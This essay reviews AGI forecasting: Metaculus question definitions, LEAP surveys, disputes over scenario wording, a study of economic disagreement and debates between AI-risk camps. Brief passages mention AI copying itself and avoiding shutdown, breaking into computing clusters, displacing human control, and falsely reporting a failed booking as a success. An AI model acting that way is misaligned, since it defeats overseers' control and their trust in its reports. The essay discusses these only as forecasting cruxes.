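Metaculus has an easier AGI question and a harder one. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier one, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) followed seven months later. In each, forecasters predict the date of the first AI system that meets four conditions.

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
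|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions |
| Score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large knowledge test, and 90% on average |
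| Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

The weak question describes all four of its tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. The general question has a higher bar. In its copy on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the tests only have to be ones that "at least some humans" can complete.

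Both milestones require a single "unified" system to meet all four conditions, so a developer can't pass by packaging a chatbot with a separate game-playing program. In the general question, a unified system must be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on a knowledge question or report its progress while it builds the car. The knowledge test is itself a conjunction, so a system that averages 95% but scores 70% in one subject fails.

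The general question can resolve through a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. So even when the definition is a list of tests, people may have to settle a dispute about whether a system passed.

### How the dates have moved

In 2020, the median forecast put general AI about 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organization 80,000 Hours. The median then fell steeply, but it has moved in both directions since early 2025.

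| Date of forecast | Median for general AI | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | Not available |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | Not available |

The March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the question. In December, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with about 1,900 forecasters. Its median had returned to April 2030, where it stood in February 2025, although that date was now a little over three years away instead of about five. The four conditions did not get easier in that time, so the median's movements reflect changes in forecasters' beliefs about AI or in who was forecasting.

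When a Manifold user opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI on October 18, 2025. Twelve days after that date, they expected it in October 2027.

At that point, the medians for the two Metaculus questions were five years and eight months apart. Both questions had between 1,700 and 1,800 forecasters, many of whom had probably answered both, so most of this gap must come from the difference between their lists of tests. But the middle half of the forecast for general AI alone covered almost 17 years. That range combines each forecaster's uncertainty with disagreement between forecasters, so the date is still very uncertain even with a precise list of tests.

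### Which condition comes last

Forecasters give one date for when all the conditions will be met, so the platform doesn't record which condition they expect to be met last. Their comments and some narrower questions give clues.

People have changed their minds about which condition for weakly general AI will be met last. In May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the Turing test the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail. Later, a bettor on the Manifold market gave two other reasons for betting against weak AGI by the end of 2025: *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

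By February 2026, the game seemed to be the only condition left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a remark by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that GPT-3 had met the Winograd condition, GPT-4 the SAT condition and GPT-4.5 the Turing test. These are three different models, but the question requires a single system to meet every condition. A newer model can probably do what an older one did, but someone would have to check.

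The SAT condition also differs between copies of the question. One requires that the system was trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, while another omits this limit. Models trained on much of the web have probably seen more than ten, so a high score might not count under the first wording.

A separate question about the game suggests that forecasters also had other obstacles in mind. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median of April 2026 for learning the game in under 30 minutes. The weak AGI question allows 100 hours, yet its median was about 18 months later. Forecasters may have expected a specialized program to master the game before a system that can also hold a conversation does. But only 62 people answered the narrower question, and they may have been more optimistic than those who answered the weak AGI question.

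A similar Metaculus question about the Turing test, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), is of little use. Only five people forecast the date, with a median of July 2031, and the platform eventually resolved the question as ambiguous. The AGI question avoids some of this problem by requiring a test "of the type" that would win the prize, but someone then has to decide what type that is. Metaculus administrators consulted transcripts of past contests, in which judges had asked the chatbots Winograd-style questions.

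Of the conditions for general AI, assembling the model car is the most likely to be met last. 80,000 Hours points out that robotics is behind other areas of AI. In December 2025, forecasters on another Metaculus question expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, within about a year of the date then forecast for general AI. This is consistent with the robotics requirement pushing back the general AI forecast, but doesn't prove it, since a household robot has to do much more than assemble one model car.

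### Too strict and too easy

80,000 Hours argues that the definition of general AI is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because it includes robotics, so an AI that could do most remote jobs or help with scientific research might not count. It is too lenient because none of the four conditions tests whether a system can work toward a goal over a long period or come up with new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

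Other readers also disagree about whether the criteria are too demanding or too weak. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, thinks they describe something closer to a weak superintelligence than to AGI. Bettors on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the probability of "yes" at 76%. Very few people have bet, though, and the market's creator will settle it by deciding whether the system that meets the criteria feels general enough to call AGI.

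The two complaints are compatible because a conjunctive definition can include a component someone considers irrelevant and omit one they consider essential. If the definition dropped the model car and added long projects, someone who expects robots to be the last obstacle would give an earlier date, and someone who expects long projects to take until 2045 would give a later one.

The complaint about robotics is fair if the forecast is supposed to show when AI will transform office work or research. It is weaker if AGI is supposed to replace human labor in general, since much of that labor is physical. Even then, assembling a model car is a poor test. A company might not bother to attempt it, which would delay the milestone for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, or it might train a robot on this kind of assembly and pass the test without having a generally capable robot.

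Forecasters who use the same multi-part definition of AGI can still disagree about when it will arrive. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters, people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts, answered a question with the same definition in 2022. Their median forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance by 2027. The 21-year gap is not a clean measure of disagreement, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but the written conditions can't explain any of it.

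### LEAP asks what its panel will decide

LEAP includes computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people who work in the AI industry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Superforecasters and members of the public also answered the survey. The panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year they expect this to happen if it does.

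The definition requires a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

This definition leaves out robotics, as critics of the Metaculus question would like. It is much looser on cost than Grace and colleagues' HLMI, which requires machines to do tasks more cheaply than human workers. But it is stricter than a simple threshold of 90% of all tasks. Suppose there are ten occupations, each with 100 tasks. A system that does every task in nine of them and none in the tenth does 90% of tasks overall, but it fails LEAP's test, which requires 90% in each occupation.

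The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches a majority in time, so it is not a median date in the usual sense. Someone who held the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). The probability would reach 50% around 2057, about halfway between those dates. Comparing LEAP's 2050 directly with HLMI's 2047 therefore makes the forecasts look more similar than they are.

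A footnote to the same results defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Outperforming the best human is much harder than outperforming nine professionals out of ten. The footnote's definition also sets no limit on cost and does not require success in every occupation. Someone who quotes this definition next to the 2050 forecast would attach that date to a substantially different milestone.

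The same survey included a question about a single, measurable capability. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. LEAP's panelists forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert at least eight hours.

| Milestone | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
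|---|---|---|
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
| Panel majority agrees that AGI exists, if it ever does before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

The public's median forecast for the software tasks was 2037. When the survey began, the longest such tasks AI could complete took an expert about an hour and a half. Before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

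The experts' median date for AGI is 20 years later than their median date for the software tasks, and the superforecasters' is 19 years later, while the two groups differ by only two or three years on each milestone. Panelists can therefore expect AI to do a full day's programming soon and still expect AGI, under LEAP's definition, to take decades. These medians don't show that definitions matter far more than beliefs, because they hide disagreement within each group.

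The reason for those 20 years is unclear from the forecasts. Panelists may expect AI to be slow to master other occupations, such as law or management, or the last few tasks in each. They may also expect it to be too expensive, or expect the capability to arrive well before most panelists agree that it has.

That last possibility arises because the question asks when the panel will judge that the definition has been met. Suppose that a system meets the written definition in 2042, but 60% of the panel denies it until 2046 because they disagree about which tasks are "economically useful". A forecaster who foresees this should answer 2046. Forecasters are then partly predicting future disagreement about the definition, even though everyone today is reading the same one.

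### Three scenarios that bundle capabilities

LEAP's first survey instead gave panelists three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. Each covers a range of abilities, including research, software, creative work and robotics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach and the results.

| Area | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
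|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Helps research teams make rapid but incremental advances | Cuts research that takes years to days, weeks or months |
| Software | Does about half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform it |
| Writing | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
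| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do these chores in any US home as fast as most people, without help | Do such chores in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

Under the instructions, an AI system has an ability if it is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than one. The system doesn't have to be in use.

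Panelists don't have to treat these bundles as conjunctive milestones, though they look like them. The institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which scenario "best matches" progress to date, and panelists can choose a scenario even if parts of it haven't come true. The instructions acknowledge that progress may be slow in some areas and fast in others, and ask for a judgment "in sum".

Panelists' answers will therefore depend on how they weigh the parts. Suppose that by 2030, no freelance programmer can compete with AI, but robots still need help with the dishwasher. One panelist may choose rapid progress because of the programming, and another moderate progress because of the robots. They agree on every fact but, like Ana and Ben, disagree about what counts. A bundle can work better as the premise of another question. For example, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in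 *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, rather than about the pace of progress.

In 2025, LEAP asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. The experts' average was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The institute initially reported these figures as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios.

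### The dispute over the scenarios

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario involves a great deal of progress and describes something close to AGI. Because there was no option for less progress, readers might have seen large advances as the minimum to expect. Bouchard later pointed out that Metaculus forecasters, who tend to be optimistic about AI, didn't expect a general household robot until mid-2032, although the slow scenario has robots doing some chores by 2030.

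Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that slow progress would still be the best match if AI fell short of the description. He also defended having only three scenarios, saying that more would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, thought that AI in 2025 was already close to most of the abilities in the slow scenario. He added that panelists would have given that scenario more than 28% if they had considered it a very high bar.

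That last argument is weak. As Bouchard answered, one can't tell from a single version of a question whether its wording influenced people, because nobody knows how they would have answered another version. AI Impacts found the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL only because it asked both questions. A randomized comparison with a fourth option, in which AI barely improves, would have tested the objection directly.

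In the same exchange, Murphy mentioned that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which another commenter found "crazy". One reader can apparently take the same few paragraphs to describe near-AGI while another takes them to describe 2025. They may disagree about how good current systems are, or about what it means to handle a job or write a respectable story. Either way, two panelists who gave the same percentage could be expecting very different futures.

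Bouchard's other main criticism was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal developed this point and persuaded the institute that it had made an error.

A simplified example shows the problem. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, the panelist expects 90% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, the panelist expects 10% to choose it anyway. The average share is

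0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

The best answer is therefore 26% under a scoring rule that penalizes squared error, and 10%, the more likely of the two outcomes, under one that penalizes absolute error. Neither answer equals the 20% probability the panelist gives to rapid progress. Another panelist might answer 26% without expecting any particular future, because the descriptions seem vague enough to split the vote whatever happens.

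One panelist, David Mathers, admitted to estimating the chance that each scenario would get the most votes instead of answering the question as written. Careful forecasters can easily make this mistake when a question comes with several pages of description. LEAP's respondents spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, much longer than AI Impacts' respondents, yet Murphy and colleagues also had to drop a question about AI in schools because people had interpreted it in opposite ways.

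Murphy explained that the institute asked about votes because a question with a definite answer lets the researchers reward accuracy, whereas nobody can score an opinion about whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, another author, argued that it is useful to separate one stubborn expert's view from what that expert thinks the others will conclude. But a single number can't do this, because it combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel. titotal suggested asking first for the panelist's own probability, then asking a separate question about the panel that the researchers could score.

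By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose rapid progress. The correction fixes the description of the results but can't show how many people had answered a different question. Karger maintained that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which are based on several other questions. Neither critic claimed the error invalidated those findings.

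### Leaving the definition to a named judge

A question can name one person to decide the outcome instead of polling a panel. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
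| All experts (12–15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts in AI (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Naming Bostrom as the judge avoids arguments about whether a model car or an Atari game belongs in the definition. Everyone also forecasts the same event, and one clear statement from him is enough to settle it. But forecasters have to guess what he would accept. One might assume that the "most human professions" standard from his survey with Müller still applies, while another expects a stricter one. A question that runs to 2100 also needs a substitute judge, since Bostrom was born in 1973.

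Superforecasters gave similar forecasts whether the question left the definition of AGI to Bostrom or used Metaculus's four conditions. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and about a 25% chance that AI would meet the four conditions by 2048. They may have expected Bostrom to require something similar, or they may have had a general date for advanced AI in mind and paid little attention to the question's definition.

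The experts' probability for 2050 was more than twice the superforecasters'. The experts may have expected faster progress or thought Bostrom would be easier to convince. The groups were small, so some of the difference could also be chance. Asking each forecaster what Bostrom would need to see would have helped separate the first two explanations.

Bettors sometimes reject a market's choice of judge. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 was to resolve based on agreement among "industry experts". One user wanted to bet but declined because they considered such experts "biased", and asked the market's creator to define the event instead.

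## Studies that separate sources of disagreement

A survey can separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects by asking people what they would expect if AI reached a stated level. Karger and colleagues used this design to study why experts disagree about what AI will do to the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast economic growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, spending about eight hours each on average.

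They also gave a probability for each of three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress), as in LEAP's first survey. They then forecast the economic outcomes twice, once unconditionally and once assuming that a given scenario had come true.

The results are relevant to the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 claim that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters mostly agree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy but disagree about whether such AI is coming.

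### From individual forecasts to four shares

For economic growth, each respondent gave a low, a middle and a high forecast (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), both all things considered and assuming rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of three. They then worked out what the same person must expect if progress is not rapid, since the overall forecast has to be a weighted mix of the two cases. Suppose an economist expects growth of 2.5% overall and 4% with rapid progress, which they think has a 20% chance. Their forecast without rapid progress, x, must satisfy

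0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × x = 2.5%

so x is about 2.1%. This step merges slow and moderate progress into a single case. Some people's answers implied a curve with negative variance, which is impossible, so the analysis left them out. Among economists, this removed 11% to 21% of the forecasts, depending on the question.

Finally, Karger and colleagues pooled the curves and divided the total variance into four parts. These are the shares for the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030:

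| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which level AI will reach | 0.3% |

More than four fifths of the variance comes from the economists' own uncertainty. Of the variance that comes from disagreement, 98% is about the effects of AI and 2% is about AI itself. The pattern is the same for the other outcomes and groups of respondents. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that experts disagree mainly about the economics.

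### Why disagreement about AI counts for so little

The economists disagreed about how fast AI would progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But their median growth forecast for 2030 rose only from 2.0% with slow progress to 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress.

The formulas behind the table show why this matters. The variance that comes from disagreement about the level of AI equals

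(difference in average growth between the two cases)² × (variance of the probabilities for rapid progress)

The published shares imply that average growth differs by about 1 percentage point between the two cases, and that the economists' probabilities for rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 0.08. Multiplying 1² by 0.08² gives 0.0064, or about 0.3% of the total variance of 2.23.

The conclusion would have been the same if the economists had disagreed much more sharply about AI progress. Suppose 14% of them had been certain of rapid progress and the other 86% certain it wouldn't happen, with the average growth forecast for each case unchanged. The share for this disagreement would then have been about 5%, less than a third of the 16.1% for disagreement about effects.

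The method can produce the opposite result when people expect AI to have a larger effect on growth. In an example from the paper's appendix, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring growth of 8%, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6%. Without rapid progress, they expect 2.0% and 2.4%, respectively. Disagreement about which scenario will happen makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about effects only 3%. If both kept the same probabilities but expected growth of 3.3% with rapid progress, close to the real economists' median, the share from disagreement about which scenario will happen would fall to about 4%.

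The 0.3% therefore applies to growth forecasts and can't be carried over to AGI timelines. Disagreement about the level of AI can have little effect on a growth forecast if growth is insensitive to AI, but this can't happen in a timeline survey, where the level of AI is itself the outcome. The closest equivalent to the scenarios would be a set of definitions, as in the invented grid of three forecasters.

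### What the scenarios leave open

The survey's dates also make it harder to find an effect of AI by 2030. The growth forecast covers average growth from 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. Even someone who expects AI to transform the economy might forecast little of that change for a period that ends a year earlier.

The 2050 forecasts have the opposite problem, because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress can picture very different AI in 2050, and the calculation counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about effects. For the labor force participation rate (the share of adults who work or look for work), disagreement within scenarios rises from 11.6% of the variance in 2030 to 39.7% in 2050. Some of that increase may be disagreement about AI progress after 2030.

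Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides disagreement about AI in the same way. An economist who is almost sure of slow progress will expect lower growth in the merged case than one who leans toward moderate progress, even if they agree about how each would affect growth. The published quartiles suggest that this hidden disagreement is small, probably one or two percentage points of the total variance. Counting it would raise the share for disagreement about AI several times over but leave it far below the share for disagreement about effects.

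Karger and colleagues acknowledge the further problem that each scenario bundles mental and physical work. Suppose two economists both assume rapid progress, but one pictures robots in every factory and the other pictures only very good software. If the first expects far fewer people to be working than the second does, the calculation attributes the difference to their views of the economy, even though they have different capabilities in mind.

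They think this had a limited effect, because respondents' written explanations were fairly consistent. Those who departed from the scenario text mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. This is reassuring if nearly everyone made the same adjustment, but if some respondents took the text literally, they were forecasting a different scenario from the rest. Either way, respondents given a set of capabilities tended to treat robotics separately, and Cotra and Lee also disagreed about robotics.

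### Could Cunningham still be right?

Two comparisons support the finding that views about AI have little influence on these economic forecasts. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected slightly higher growth than the others, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped substantially. LEAP's panel, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely than the original respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

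Cunningham's claim fits some well-known disputes better. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that the AI adoption he considers realistic in the near term will add only about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which growth could accelerate without limit, but these models assume that AI can automate both production and research. Karger and colleagues themselves say that the two positions are partly reconcilable, because they use the same economic mechanisms but apply them to different AI.

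Karger and colleagues note that their sample and scenarios may also miss the most extreme expectations in the AI industry. Even so, in the scenario with rapid AI progress by 2030, the AI experts' median forecast for growth around 2050 was 5.3%, compared with the economists' 3.5%. This looks like disagreement about economics, unless the AI experts expected AI to improve much more than the economists did over the following two decades, which the scenario doesn't specify.

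### Uncertainty and disagreement in LEAP

LEAP's first three surveys allow a simpler split, between each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement across experts. Murphy and colleagues combined all the questions that let experts express uncertainty and found that experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement for 51%. In the growth forecasts, disagreement made up only about 16%.

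The type of question probably explains much of that difference. Economic growth has a long historical record, which the economic survey displayed prominently, and Karger and colleagues suspect that their respondents relied on it too heavily. LEAP asked about quantities with little or no track record, such as the share of work hours in which people will use generative AI, so experts had no familiar number to start from and were more likely to disagree.

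The 51% includes both kinds of disagreement that matter for timelines, in unknown proportions. In one question, experts forecast the score that AI will reach by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days each. The median expert expected 75%, while 23% of experts expected at least 90%. A test score leaves little room for different interpretations, so these experts probably disagree about capabilities.

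Experts also forecast what share of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. The top quarter of experts expected more than half, and the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. Some of this gap could come from the definition. The question counts drugs discovered using AI methods that became available after 2022, but a company may use such methods at one step out of twenty, and experts can differ on whether that makes the drug AI-discovered.

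Murphy and colleagues also found only small, rarely statistically significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. This fits the suggestion by Sarma and colleagues that computer scientists and economists often sound far apart because they forecast different events. When both professions answer the same question, most of the gap disappears, but people within each profession still disagree.

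### How much do definitions explain?

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions drive "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI. The evidence for "some" and the evidence for "not all" are of very different quality. For "some", they can cite the randomized comparison of HLMI and FAOL.

For "not all", the review relies on the observation that close colleagues disagree. This is consistent with published exchanges such as the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil, but it is not a measurement. The review collects existing research and adds no new data, so it doesn't show whether "some" means a tenth of the disagreement or nine tenths.

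*Why They Disagree* (2025) measures sources of disagreement in a related debate, about the risks of AI. It breaks arguments into chains of premises, pairs optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, and classifies the premises at which each pair diverges. For extinction risk, 40.1% of these divergences occur at premises about causes and 25.7% at forecasts. Both types are overrepresented, since they make up 28.6% and 10.7% of all premises, respectively.

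By this count, disputes over definitions can make up at most about a third of the divergences in that debate. The true effect of definitions could be larger, because this approach depends on what people state. It would count a gap like Ana and Ben's as a disagreement about a forecast, even if it came entirely from their definitions.

### Two camps and one definition

Researchers can also have opponents debate each other to find out what remains in dispute once everyone uses the same terms. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe such an exchange, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It involved 11 people concerned about AI risk, all experts in the field, and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

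Both camps forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The written definition covered human extinction and two forms of permanent collapse, such as a population that stays below 1 million for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate explained only part of the concerned group's small change, since three of the six who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

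Each camp could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both camps also thought AI would probably become very capable this century. The project defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics' median probability that it would exist by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

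People who gave these similar figures could still expect very different dates, since someone with a median of 2035 and someone with a median of 2070 might both give 90% by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues do list the time until AI far exceeds humans in all relevant domains as one of the main sources of disagreement.

The camps were much further apart on a broader milestone, when they would agree that AI had "displaced humans" as the main force shaping the future. At that point, AI would have at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

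Some of the skeptics' reasons concern components that the definition of powerful AI leaves out. They argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans. A system can meet the definition of powerful AI and still lack up to 5% of cognitive domains and all physical work. The time a forecaster puts between the two milestones therefore depends partly on how quickly they expect those gaps to close, and it may be centuries if they expect slow progress. It also depends on whether they expect people to keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

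The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in many specific AI capabilities, which people often argue about, was a weak crux.

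Even the METR question had parts of unequal difficulty. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was unsure whether an AI would only have to restart deactivated copies of itself or would have to break into secured computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder. Two participants could therefore agree on the probability of a positive finding while imagining AIs with quite different abilities.

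The camps moved so little, even with a shared definition and weeks of discussion, that their disagreement must come largely from beliefs. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of it to general outlooks. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. But the participants were chosen for their strong disagreement about risk and are not typical forecasters, so the exchange can't show how much definitions matter in an ordinary survey.

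### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In November 2025, writers from another pair of opposing camps published a joint statement of their areas of agreement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon far surpasses people. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both appeared in April 2025.

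They defined "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems can do virtually everything people can, equally well, faster and more cheaply. The three authors on the "AI 2027" side had median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival.

Kapoor and Narayanan gave no date, but they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. A machine that meets the agreed definition would leave few such jobs, so their view implies a date after 2075. The two sides are at least 40 years apart under the same written definition, while the three co-authors on the "AI 2027" side are within five years of each other.

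Kapoor and colleagues had surprisingly similar expectations for the next few years. They all thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but that even at the end of 2029 it might not reliably manage simple errands such as booking a flight on an ordinary website. Several of them had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, but found none. The two sides in the 2023 exchange had likewise disagreed little about its cruxes.

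The remaining disagreement was mostly about how capabilities develop. "AI 2027" predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan think that strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because building it would require repeated feedback from real-world use, which would limit the pace. They also see a much wider gap between doing well on a benchmark and doing a job.

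Agreeing on a definition did not settle every question of meaning. Kapoor and Narayanan regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. If a company built a system that could in principle do any job but that nobody had yet fitted into a workplace, "AI 2027" might count it as strong AGI while Kapoor and Narayanan would not. In a separate reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes to Kapoor and Narayanan the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". A survey that asked only for a date would record both answers as "never", although "meaningless" is an objection to the definition and "impossible" is a forecast.

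The clearest disagreement about a single component concerns reliability on everyday tasks. Both sides accept that AI makes mistakes no human travel agent would, such as booking a trip to the wrong city and then reporting success. "AI 2027" projects that developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years and could plausibly do so within five, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to take much longer.

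## What happened as individual capabilities arrived

AI systems have now reached some of the capabilities that people forecast individually, so researchers can score those forecasts. Where two groups gave different odds of AI reaching the same test score, the result shows which group was closer.

### Forecasts of test results

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament also asked how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm that AGI exists. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group gave to the actual results. Three of the report's four AI questions were about test scores: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).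 The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. Both groups answered the same questions, so different definitions can hardly explain the gap. But even the experts gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance.

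The four results are probably not separate pieces of evidence for the experts, because one surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models, probably led to all of them. If they were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. With a shared cause, the experts' advantage could be as small as a factor of two or three.

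The experts' accuracy on questions in their own fields was nearly identical to the superforecasters', so they were not better forecasters in general. Both groups also overestimated progress on at least one technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast for its 2024 price was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

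LEAP's more recent forecasts also tended to underestimate AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a LEAP panelist, compares several of these forecasts with what happened. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath in 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
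| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, by the end of 2030 | 33% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
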